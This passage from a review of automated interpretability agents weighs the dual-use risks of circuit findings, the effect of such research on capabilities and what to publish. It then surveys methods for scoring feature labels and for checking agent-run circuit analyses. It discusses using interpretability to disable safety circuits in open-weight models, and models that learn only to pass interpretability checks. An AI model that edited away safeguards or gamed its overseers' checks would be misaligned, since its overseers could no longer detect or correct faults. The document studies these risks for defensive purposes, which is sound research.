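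*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents an automated method for tracing circuits. It notes that the method needs a model's weights and activations, so it does not enable new attacks on closed models. It warns, however, that somebody could use such findings to alter safety-relevant circuits in open-weight models. For a closed model, only the developer and those it trusts can run the agent.

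This protection is weaker for findings about where a behaviour is located in a model, because they can be shared without the weights. If a developer publishes an analysis of how its closed model recognises dangerous requests, people who can only send the model text may still learn something about which requests it will miss. They would need the weights to edit the model and change that behaviour.

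For open-weight models, the strongest objection is that anyone who can run an interpretability agent on the weights can also fine-tune them. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training often suppresses a model's dangerous abilities without removing them. Further training can restore them, sometimes by accident when the training is for an unrelated task. Someone who wants an unrestrained model for their own use therefore has little need to understand its circuits.

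However, fine-tuning does not always work. Barez and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered material on biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant to malicious fine-tuning even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such material. This doesn't show that interpretability would have succeeded where fine-tuning failed. An agent would probably do no better, because it can't locate knowledge that a model never learned. Connecting the model to a search engine is a more realistic way around the filtering, and Barez and colleagues mention this as a limit of filtering.

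Interpretability might help an attacker change a model more precisely. Early methods for editing a model's knowledge substantially damaged its other abilities, and newer ones have largely reduced those side effects. Barez and colleagues warn that as these methods become more precise, they are more likely to allow undetected harmful changes. Precision matters more to someone who passes an altered model on to others, because obvious damage would make them suspicious, than to someone who keeps it for private use and may not mind the damage. Interpretability is not the only way to make such changes, since researchers can plant hidden behaviours through training alone.

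The claim about cost has some support, since InterpAgent found and labelled features very cheaply. But labelling a feature is only the first step in attacking or repairing a model. Barez and colleagues also report that current white-box tools, such as activation oracles, have not given interpretability agents clear gains over agents that only question the target model. If that holds for attackers too, access to a model's internals may so far add little to what an agent can learn by questioning it.

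Automation may matter more because it reduces the skill needed than because it reduces the cost. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields order corrections without understanding how AI works internally, as in the earlier example of the medical model. But anyone else with access could also order changes without that understanding, and the system would have to judge whether a requested change was really a correction. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* similarly lists as a benefit that automatic descriptions make it easier for non-experts to inspect a model.

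Whether such a system would help unskilled attackers depends on what else they could do. Fine-tuning also takes fairly little skill, so an agent should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning software. Researchers could test this directly by giving both tools to people with no interpretability training and asking them to make a harmless change to an open model, such as stopping it from mentioning cats. They would then measure how many people succeeded, what it cost them, and what else they broke in the model. InterpAgent's low labelling costs don't show how such a test would turn out. Barez and colleagues class attacks that exploit interpretability as a current risk, but they support this with examples of what attackers could do and don't measure how much interpretability helped.

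### Whether defenders gain as much

Barez and colleagues think that advances in interpretability help both attackers and defenders, as they do in red-teaming, where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Their best example of a defensive gain is PISCES, a method for removing a chosen subject from a model's weights. It uses automated feature descriptions to find the features related to the subject, then edits the parameters that contribute to them. They report that it cut accuracy on the unwanted subject to near chance, kept general abilities intact, and was more selective than earlier methods. An interpretability agent that described features more accurately could presumably help PISCES find the relevant features. Barez and colleagues also warn that such methods may fail without any sign, leaving some knowledge accessible through particular prompts.

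This failure suggests that attackers can check an agent's findings more easily than defenders can. An attacker can try a finding, and if the safeguard fails, the finding was good enough, even if the agent's explanation of it was wrong. A defender wants to know that no dangerous behaviour remains, which one successful test can't establish. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. A plausible but incomplete report is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

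*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the hydra effect, in which a model keeps an ability after researchers disable an important component because other components take over. This redundancy can undo a developer's attempt to remove a dangerous behaviour, but it can also protect a safeguard from an attacker who tries to remove it.

Defenders have the advantage of acting first. A developer can run an agent on a model before release, fix what it finds and run it again. After releasing the weights, the developer can't repair other people's copies, and any later discovery is available to attackers as well as defenders. With a closed model, the developer keeps this advantage throughout deployment. So the argument that agents add to the danger is weak for closed models if the findings stay private, and strongest for capable open-weight models that nobody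 examined thoroughly before release. Even for those models, the argument holds only if the agent offers attackers something that fine-tuning doesn't.

### Whether interpretability speeds up capability research

An interpretability agent does not need to train models, but this is less of an advantage if knowledge of model internals regularly leads to better models.

In 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote that interpretability had historically had little effect on capabilities, with a few recent exceptions. These included new architectures inspired by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, and an efficiency gain inspired by the logit lens. Bereska and Gavves also counted discoveries about scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with a model's size and training data. Calling these discoveries interpretability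 stretches the term, because people can measure those relationships without looking inside the model.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines two of the architecture papers. It argues that neither is likely to bring advanced AI much closer and that the architecture is unlikely to become the best available. It still concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, because the papers show that understanding models better can lead to better models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two papers with little expected effect. They do show that this can happen, but not that it happens quickly or that other researchers wouldn't have found the same improvements without interpretability.

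Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sustained study of attention mechanisms has led to numerous fundamental improvements, and it counts informal analyses based on intuition and trial and error as interpretability. Under this broad definition, interpretability has contributed a good deal to capabilities, but the contribution looks much smaller if the term covers only careful feature labelling and circuit tracing. The broad definition is probably right for interpretability agents, because an agent with a notebook can do informal analysis as easily as formal analysis.

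More recent work also explicitly aims to improve models. Zhang and colleagues group applications under alignment, capability and efficiency. They report that Sinii and colleagues (2025) trained a single steering vector that matched the reasoning performance of models fully tuned by reinforcement learning. Sergeev and Kotelnikov (2025) improved a model's language understanding by fine-tuning only 0.01% of its parameters, which they chose by measuring the impact of its attention heads. These gains were measured, but they mostly show that developers can get familiar results by training fewer parameters. Training a steering vector also doesn't require anyone to understand what the vector represents, so it is debatable how much credit interpretability deserves. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports initial success in using model internals to design reinforcement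 learning, but says that systematically turning such insights into better algorithms is still the main challenge.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to close that gap. In its example, a model trains on texts that solve mathematical problems in the style of a pirate, and learns both the mathematics and the style. To see what a text of *T* tokens would teach, Goodfire scores each SAE feature *j*:

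*s*ⱼ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ⱼₜ (*f*ⱼ · *g*ₜ)

Here *a*ⱼₜ is the feature's activation at token *t*, *f*ⱼ is its direction, and *g*ₜ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the training error fastest. A large score, positive or negative, suggests that training on this text would change the model's use of that feature. A developer could then keep the lesson about mathematics and discard the one about pirates. Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way, but that other algorithms work.

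Goodfire presents this as a way to align models, but also expects it to help them learn from fewer examples and get much more out of the same computing power. The company says that it isn't trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that its scientific aims require only tools and agents for studying specialised models. Its intentions don't prevent others from using the methods it publishes for other purposes.

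A more extreme worry is that a very capable AI could use interpretability on itself. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a post from 2023, argues that a system that worked out how cognition works could redesign itself and improve very rapidly, although its author still thought at the time that automating interpretability was a good thing. The argument depends on whether intelligence has a compact explanation. If a model's ability consists largely of very many learned details, a full account of them might be nearly as large as the model and offer few shortcuts to improving it. Evidence from agents that label neurons can't settle this, because the worry is about much stronger systems.

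The evidence so far supports a more modest concern. Interpretability has produced useful efficiency gains, and agents could produce them faster, but the published gains are small compared with what developers have achieved with more data and computation. Developers could make the trade-off easier to judge by reporting how much each new method helps people find or fix a fault and how much it improves the model's general performance.

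### Who may run the agent, and what to publish

Small research models such as GPT-2 are weak and their weights are public, so there is little to protect, and open results let others check the agent's work. A developer that plans to release a capable model openly needs to take more care beforehand, since it can't control who runs agents on the model after release. The developer of a closed model has the most choice. It can limit which staff and outside auditors may run the agent, keep logs, and withhold permission to write weights from agents that only need to read activations. Barez and colleagues recommend access control and auditability for deployed models because of the harm knowledge editing can do.

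Developers also have to decide whether to use an agent's findings in training. If they train a model until their interpretability tools find nothing wrong, the model may have learned only to pass those tools' checks. Goodfire acknowledges this problem and suggests using techniques that take little compute during training and reserving different ones, including interpretability agents, for the final test. It says that a measure for detecting made-up facts kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning when it was run on a frozen copy of the model. This result is encouraging, but it is the company's own account and covers only one behaviour. Goodfire also concedes that different techniques may miss the same problems, because many of them rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

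Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours, withhold them where necessary, and work with developers to fix a deployed model's failures before describing them in public. They oppose restricting interpretability research as a whole, because openness lets independent researchers replicate results and find failures that would otherwise be missed. Their approach seems better than keeping most good work private, especially for agents' work, because outsiders need to check it. A developer can publish its agent's methods and error rates but show the exact components behind a deployed safeguard only to auditors.

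The rule is harder to apply to an agent's output than to a research paper. A researcher can consider a paper's risks before releasing it, but an agent may label every feature in a model, and the few dangerous entries would be mixed in with thousands about French, bow ties and quotation marks. A developer could use another language model to screen the list for sensitive descriptions. But Barez and colleagues warn that features with harmless-looking descriptions can still influence deceptive behaviour, and this screening could miss them.

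## Checking the label of a single neuron or feature

Anyone who uses an agent's feature labels to screen for dangerous features, repair a model or judge whether it is safe relies on those labels being right. But a label can be right in more than one sense, and most tests check only one of them.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose an agent labels a unit (a neuron or a feature) "bow ties". At its weakest, the label means that, of the pictures the agent has already seen, the ones that activate the unit most contain bow ties. People usually also read it as a prediction that the unit will respond to bow ties in new pictures and to nothing else. They may take it to describe the unit's effect as well, for example that the unit makes the network more likely to answer "groom".

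The prediction can be false even when the description is true, especially if the agent has looked only at the strongest activations. Even a correct prediction may leave the effect unknown. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit either case. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has separate tasks for describing what activates a feature and predicting what happens when somebody changes an activation.

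Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the prediction an exact form. Let *E* be the label, ⟦*E*⟧ the set of texts it refers to, and *a*(*q*) the unit's activation on a text *q*. The label is right for a set of test texts if, for every *q* among them,

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧

If a label is correct, the unit is active on all the texts that the label covers and only on those. A test can fairly mark a label wrong only if it is clear what the label excludes, and for many labels it isn't. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in over 30% of the labels that OpenAI published for GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks.

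### Simulation scoring

OpenAI needed a way to mark GPT-4's labels without reading them all. In its method, simulation scoring, another copy of GPT-4 reads only the label and a passage, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. If *a*ᵢ is the real activation at token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the simulated one, and there are *n* tokens, the score is their correlation:

*ρ* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*ₛ)

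Here *ā* and *s̄* are the averages and *σ*ₐ and *σ*ₛ the standard deviations. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average for neurons in one layer was 0.147. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI reached an average of 0.718 in that layer by searching for new directions in activation space instead of using the neurons themselves. The search adjusted each direction to make its activations match the simulated ones more closely. This finds directions that are easy to label, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

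The weak point of simulation scoring was its sample of passages. Neurons are rarely active, so OpenAI often mixed passages that produced the highest activations with passages drawn at random. Huang and colleagues report that the published scores came from ten passages per neuron, five of each kind. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the label covers is wrong. The mistake shows only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001, which is very unlikely, so a label that is much too broad can get a perfect score. A member of OpenAI's team noticed during the project that the labels were overly broad.

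In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two simple checks on 18 such measures. They started with the inputs that a correct label covers, then either deleted half of them at random, which made the label too narrow, or added wrong ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall, both explained below), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation was therefore a reasonable choice of formula for OpenAI, but it failed when computed on the mixture of top and random passages that OpenAI used.

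The difference between average activations on matching and non-matching inputs also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's main test as a version of this measure. A label that names only half of what activates a neuron can still score well, because the pictures that match the label produce high activations. MAIA's pooled prompts only partly fix this problem.

Researchers have also adapted simulation to vision models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used an image-text matching model as the simulator and found that earlier labels, including MILAN's, performed poorly.

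### Detection scoring

Simulating an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, and most of it is wasted on SAE features because they are inactive on nearly every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore treats a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

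For each feature, the researchers used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. They took ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Labels written only from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but they missed many of the weaker activations. A test on only the strongest activations would not have shown this.

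With Llama 70B as the marker, detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that works with closed models. Detection agreed with human ratings of 81 labels almost as well as simulation did, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60, and fuzzing agreed better, at 0.69. There is now little reason to use simulation for labelling on this scale.

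### One label, many scores

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection scoring, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers nearly all the activating text, but low precision because it also covers a lot of other text. A label that mentions "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

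For example, a unit might be active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and its label might pick out 200, of which 80 are right. The label then produces 120 false alarms, misses 20 passages that activate the unit, and correctly leaves out the other 9,780.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80 of the 200 passages that the label picks out | 40% |
| Recall | 80 of the 100 passages that activate the unit | 80% |
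| F1 | 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) | 53% |
| Intersection over union | 80 of the 220 passages that are in either group | 36% |
| Correlation | Between the label's yes or no and the unit's | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 80 + 9,780 of 10,000 passages | 98.6% |
| Balanced test | Average of 80 of 100 active and 9,780 of 9,900 inactive | 89.4% |

The accuracy figure is almost meaningless because the unit is so rarely active. A label that predicted no activation anywhere would be correct on 9,900 passages, an accuracy of 99%.

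Detection scoring uses the balanced test, with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If we draw 100 inactive passages at random, we should expect only about one of the label's false alarms among them. The label's precision would then look like 98% or more on the test, although it is 40% on ordinary text. The balanced score also barely drops when a label becomes too broad. A label that picked out all 100 active passages and 100 wrong ones would score 99.5%, although half its predictions of activity would be false.

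The result depends heavily on which inactive passages the tester chooses. Random passages make the test easy, while near misses, such as "stop" after "please", make it hard. If all 100 inactive passages came from the label's 120 false alarms, the balanced score would fall from 89% to 40%. The paper that introduced detection scoring acknowledges that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

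Two other common designs would also make this label look better than it is. A sample of five random passages, as in OpenAI's scores, would include a false alarm only about 6% of the time. In the other design, which Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the most common test, people see only inputs that strongly activate the unit and judge whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so our label would score about 80% if its misses were evenly spread, and the label "any text" would score 100%.

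False positives add up when someone uses many labels together. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* tried to predict a model's activations from the labels of its features. The predictions were correct for 90% of inactive features, but producing coherent text from predictions for every feature would require about 99.9%. In an SAE with 131,000 features and about 50 active at once, like one EleutherAI studied, a 10% error rate on inactive features would add about 13,000 false activations to the 50 real ones, and even a 0.1% error rate would add 131.

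### How the best labels of 2023 did

Huang and colleagues applied their definition to 300 of OpenAI's labels, drawn at random from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covered, put each one in a sentence, and ran the sentences through GPT-2. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

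The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. The labels tested were in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own score, so the rest were presumably worse.

Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, though, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The test also counts any activation above zero, which penalizes labels written from a neuron's strongest activations. But a label that leaves out half of the activations, however weak they are, is a poor guide to when a neuron is inactive.

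People can also do this kind of checking. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the researchers paid three raters to judge 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per label. They still expected an error of 20 to 25% in the resulting correlations. Checking a million features at that price would cost about $2.2 million, so people can realistically check only a sample.

### What the unit does to the output

OpenAI also proposed a test that intervenes on the model, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. If that change is *D*ₛ, and *D*ₘ is the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, the score is

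1 − *D*ₛ / *D*ₘ

A label scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI mostly used correlation instead because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and that OpenAI found correlation a reasonable substitute. Even ablation scoring measures how well the label predicts activations, with more weight on errors that alter the output, and doesn't check whether the label describes the neuron's effect.

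Huang and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly, on tasks that GPT-2 completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers selected neurons by their labels, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the concept. On most tasks, selecting by label worked no better than selecting at random. Selecting by activations worked far better, so relevant neurons did exist, and selecting by label had missed them. But the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that one neuron is often too small a unit for a causal claim.

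In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use a newer test that checks a label against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the inputs, they have a language model use the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. For the output, they amplify the feature while the target model continues three short prompts, such as "I think". They do the same with two random features and ask GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of text matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

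They used this to compare labels written from a feature's activating passages with labels written from its effect on the model's vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, for SAE features from the neuron layers of two models:

| Label written from | Llama 3.1 8B, inputs | Llama 3.1 8B, outputs | GPT-2, inputs | GPT-2, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the feature | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
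| Tokens that the feature's direction favours | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Tokens that change most when it is amplified | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 37.1 |

In GPT-2, labels written from activating passages matched the feature's effect 34% of the time, no better than guessing. Labels written from the feature's effects matched it only slightly more often, with overlapping margins of error of about three points, and were much worse at predicting what activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found larger differences elsewhere, of up to 15 to 30 points, and combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best labels.

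One of their examples shows why it matters to check both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. A feature was active on text about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An agent that looked only at the inputs might have labelled it "business", and one that only steered the model might have labelled it "war".

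A low score on an input test can therefore mean that the feature is easier to describe by its effect. EleutherAI's researchers found a feature that made the model write words about reputation but had no simple description based on its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6. Among the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects.

### Functions with known answers

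The 2023 benchmark FIND tests descriptions against known answers, as MAIA's synthetic neurons later did. It has over 2,000 functions, and the best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of them adequately. The agent tended to get a function's general behaviour right but miss local details.

Schwettmann and colleagues checked the agent's code for numeric functions by comparing its output with the true function's, and accepted it if the normalised squared error was below 0.1. For functions that alter strings of letters, the agent produced both code and a description in words. The code had to give the right output on test strings. A language model tested the description by using it to choose which of three input-output pairs came from the function. GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its descriptions of the same functions. A vague description is often enough to pick one pair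 out of three but not to write a correct program.

The benchmark also tested whether experiments helped. On functions that respond to a concept, such as road transport, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it had to think of every input itself. It scored 0.89 when given a few examples, whether or not it also ran experiments. On factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, it scored 0.74 with the examples alone and 0.92 when it also ran experiments.

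These scores are out of date because GPT-4 is far behind current models. Newer benchmarks also use harder problems, such as the small transformers with known circuits on which Khan and colleagues tested HyVE.

### When one language model marks another's label

Most of these tests use a language model, and their reliability depends on what the model is asked to decide. The least reliable tests ask it to rate how well a label fits, as one of InterpAgent's measures does. If the model that wrote the label and the model that rates it share a misconception, the rating won't reveal it.

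Simulation and detection are better because the marker has to make a prediction, which the researchers compare with recorded activations. But the marker still has to interpret the label. Two models trained on similar text might both take "pizza and related food items" to mean Italian food, so the label scores well, while a human reader takes it to mean pizza toppings. At the extreme, a label could be a code that only language models understand. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare labels, and the people preferred the ones with higher scores.

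The score also depends on the marker's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B on average, and smaller markers gave lower detection scores. So a low score can come from a weak marker rather than a bad label, and scores from different markers aren't directly comparable.

Researchers can avoid most of this by using a language model only to write inputs, then measuring the target model's response. The precision test by Huang and colleagues and the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues both do this. The test with years needs no judge, because researchers can check directly whether the model answers 2001. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test does need a judge. In their comparison on 100 features, GPT-4o mini matched labels to text better than three graduate students did.

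An inaccurate label can still pass direct measurement if the test inputs are too easy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told the model to write neutral sentences unrelated to the label. A feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" could pass under the label "stop", because at least one of the five sentences containing "stop" might activate it and five sentences about gardening would not. InterpAgent's controls resemble the activating passages, so they are more likely to show that such a label is too broad.

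Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a label on data that was not used to produce it. For an interpretability agent, this means someone other than the agent should choose the test inputs, include near misses, and run them on the target after the agent has submitted its label. Researchers have not agreed on a standard procedure, and Barez and colleagues still list evaluation among the field's open problems.

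## Checking a longer piece of research

A researcher can test the label of one neuron by running the target model on a few hundred inputs. An account of how 20 or 60 components work together is harder to check, because the agent has chosen which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to stop, and a mistake in any of these choices can affect its conclusion. The most obvious check is to give the agent a problem that people have already solved and compare the answers.

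### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using the four-function agent described earlier. They took six published analyses in which researchers had traced the circuit for a simple task, described what its components do, and grouped them by role.

| Task | What the target model has to do | Target model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
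| Names | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Names | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Years | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 blocks of neurons | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add the "O" to "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours | Recall the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
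| Boxes | Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The researchers told the agent which components to study, so it did not have to find the circuits itself. For each component, it received 20 example prompts and some initial measurements, then ran experiments until it could describe the component's role. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, then sorted the components into groups using only these descriptions and the evidence attached to them. The researchers ran the analysis three times and repeated the sorting five times for each run.

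They scored the results in three ways. In the simplest, GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which it picks the right one. GPT-5 also does this for the agent's description of each group. If the agent forms *m* groups, *K*ⱼ is one of them, and *r*ⱼ is the number of its components that really have the role GPT-5 picked, the score is

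(1/*m*) Σⱼ *r*ⱼ / |*K*ⱼ|

The last score doesn't depend on the descriptions. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published groups so that as many components as possible fall in matching groups, and the score is the share that do. An agent that groups the right heads together can score well even if it misdescribes what they do.

Haklay and colleagues found the agent competitive with the human experts, though it seldom matched them completely. Their one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools, did about as well as the agent. If the scores are right, the agent gained almost nothing from choosing its own experiments. But the fixed set included patching results, so the one-shot version had causal evidence without requesting it.

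But an agent can score highly without learning what any of the components does. In the published analysis of the years task, one group contains all four blocks of neurons and the other contains all eight attention heads, so an agent could reproduce the grouping perfectly by sorting the components by type.

### When the published answer is doubtful

Comparing an agent with experts assumes the experts were right. The published analysis of the names task in Pythia-160M calls one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When the researchers ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

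The published label still has some value. The head picks the previous token far more often than it would if it chose at random among dozens of earlier tokens, and the label was meant to describe the head's role in one task. But the scoring gives the agent no credit for noticing that the label fits poorly.

The boxes task has a larger problem of this kind. Its published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time. One head did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output pointed most strongly to an object from the wrong box. The heads may still work as a group, with some contributing only occasionally, but the single description hides a lot of variation, and an agent would lose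 marks for accurately describing the heads that don't fit it.

### Scores that ignore the investigation

Since the scores depend only on the final answer, a lucky guess scores the same as a careful investigation that reaches the same answer. The agent often tested its hypotheses on sentences unlike the ones it had been given, which the one-shot version could not do. Haklay and colleagues consider this a major advantage, but none of their three scores can measure it.

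A broadly correct answer can also score well despite containing unsupported claims. In one published run, the agent studied a head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, such as "Mary" in the example about the drink. It correctly concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. But it added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions follow predictable patterns. None of its experiments tested that claim, and its prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported assumptions. GPT-5 only had to choose among the published descriptions, so it could match the answer to the right one without penalising the addition.

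A better score would also include marks for the steps. A reviewer could check whether the agent tested a rival explanation, whether the result could have proved the agent wrong, and whether each claim in the conclusion follows from a logged measurement. The first two checks require judgement, but a program could do part of the third.

### What the agent already knew

Claude could recite the names circuit in GPT-2, so a correct answer on that task may depend little on the experiments. In the printed reply, it gave the right layer and number for all three heads that copy the recipient's name and all four heads that stop the model from repeating the other name. GPT-5, which marked the answers, also remembered parts of the circuit.

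A backbone model can also guess well without remembering anything. Claude said that it did not recognise the boxes task, but it still proposed a mechanism much like the published one. To solve the task, a model has to link each object to its box, find the box in the question and retrieve the object, so few explanations are plausible.

To find out whether the agent was using its evidence on the names task, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments. They shuffled each result, for example by assigning the probabilities to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

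(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

With *α* = 0 the agent gets the true result, and with *α* = 1 it gets only the shuffled one. Accuracy fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot version once *α* exceeded 0.7. Memory alone can't explain their scores, because noise would then have made little difference.

Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels, which is harder to interpret. The agent could have used its memory to fill in what the noise hid, or it could have recovered the pattern from the data. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to an unrelated token and leaves "Mary" with almost nothing. At *α* = 0.7, the unrelated token has 0.63 and "Mary" has about 0.27. The pattern would be very hard to see in one prompt, but the shuffle is likely to favour a different unrelated token each time, while the correct name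 keeps its 0.27. Over ten prompts, the correct names would stand out.

The sharp fall also doesn't rule out that the hypothesis came from memory. An agent might remember what a head does, look for confirmation, and give up the idea only when the evidence contradicts it, which would produce the same curve. Renumbering the attention heads within each layer would be a more direct test, because it leaves the network's computation unchanged but makes the remembered numbers wrong. The agent would still remember which kinds of head to expect, so unpublished circuits would be a safer test, such as new versions of the small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test HyVE.

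### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also use the head swaps mentioned earlier to build a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Part of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and the rest determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each part separately for every pair of heads and run the model on 40 examples. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

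*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. JSD₁ compares the model's predictions before and after swapping the weights that control attention, and JSD₂ does the same for the weights that pass on information.

They then calculate how well a grouping fits these distances. If *a* is a head's average distance from the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, the head's silhouette score is

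(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is close to 1 when a head is much more like its own group than any other, and negative when it seems to belong elsewhere. These are the averages for the names task in GPT-2:

| Grouping | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 | – |
| Human experts | 0.21 | – |
| Agent | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| One-shot version | −0.08 | 0.21 |

The experts' groups fit best, which suggests that the score measures something real. On this task, groupings closer to the experts' tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was positive on three of the other four tasks but almost zero on the names task in Pythia. The agent's average score was better than the one-shot version's, but the scores of their individual runs overlapped, and the best one-shot run equalled the experts. On the boxes task, the agent and the one-shot version averaged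 −0.13 and −0.09, much worse than the experts' 0.17.

This lets a researcher compare several runs of an agent and pick the most coherent grouping without knowing the correct one. But the swaps test only the groups, so an agent that grouped the right heads and misdescribed what they do would get the same score. Two heads could also seem alike because neither has much effect on the examples used. And an agent that remembered the published groups would score the same as the experts, so the measure does not rule out memorization.

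### Running the code again

An open-ended investigation has no published answer to compare it with, and its conclusions may rest on thousands of lines of code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check such work. Tan, one of its developers, had presented it in his 2025 talk. MechEvalAgent reads the plan, code and report, and runs the code.

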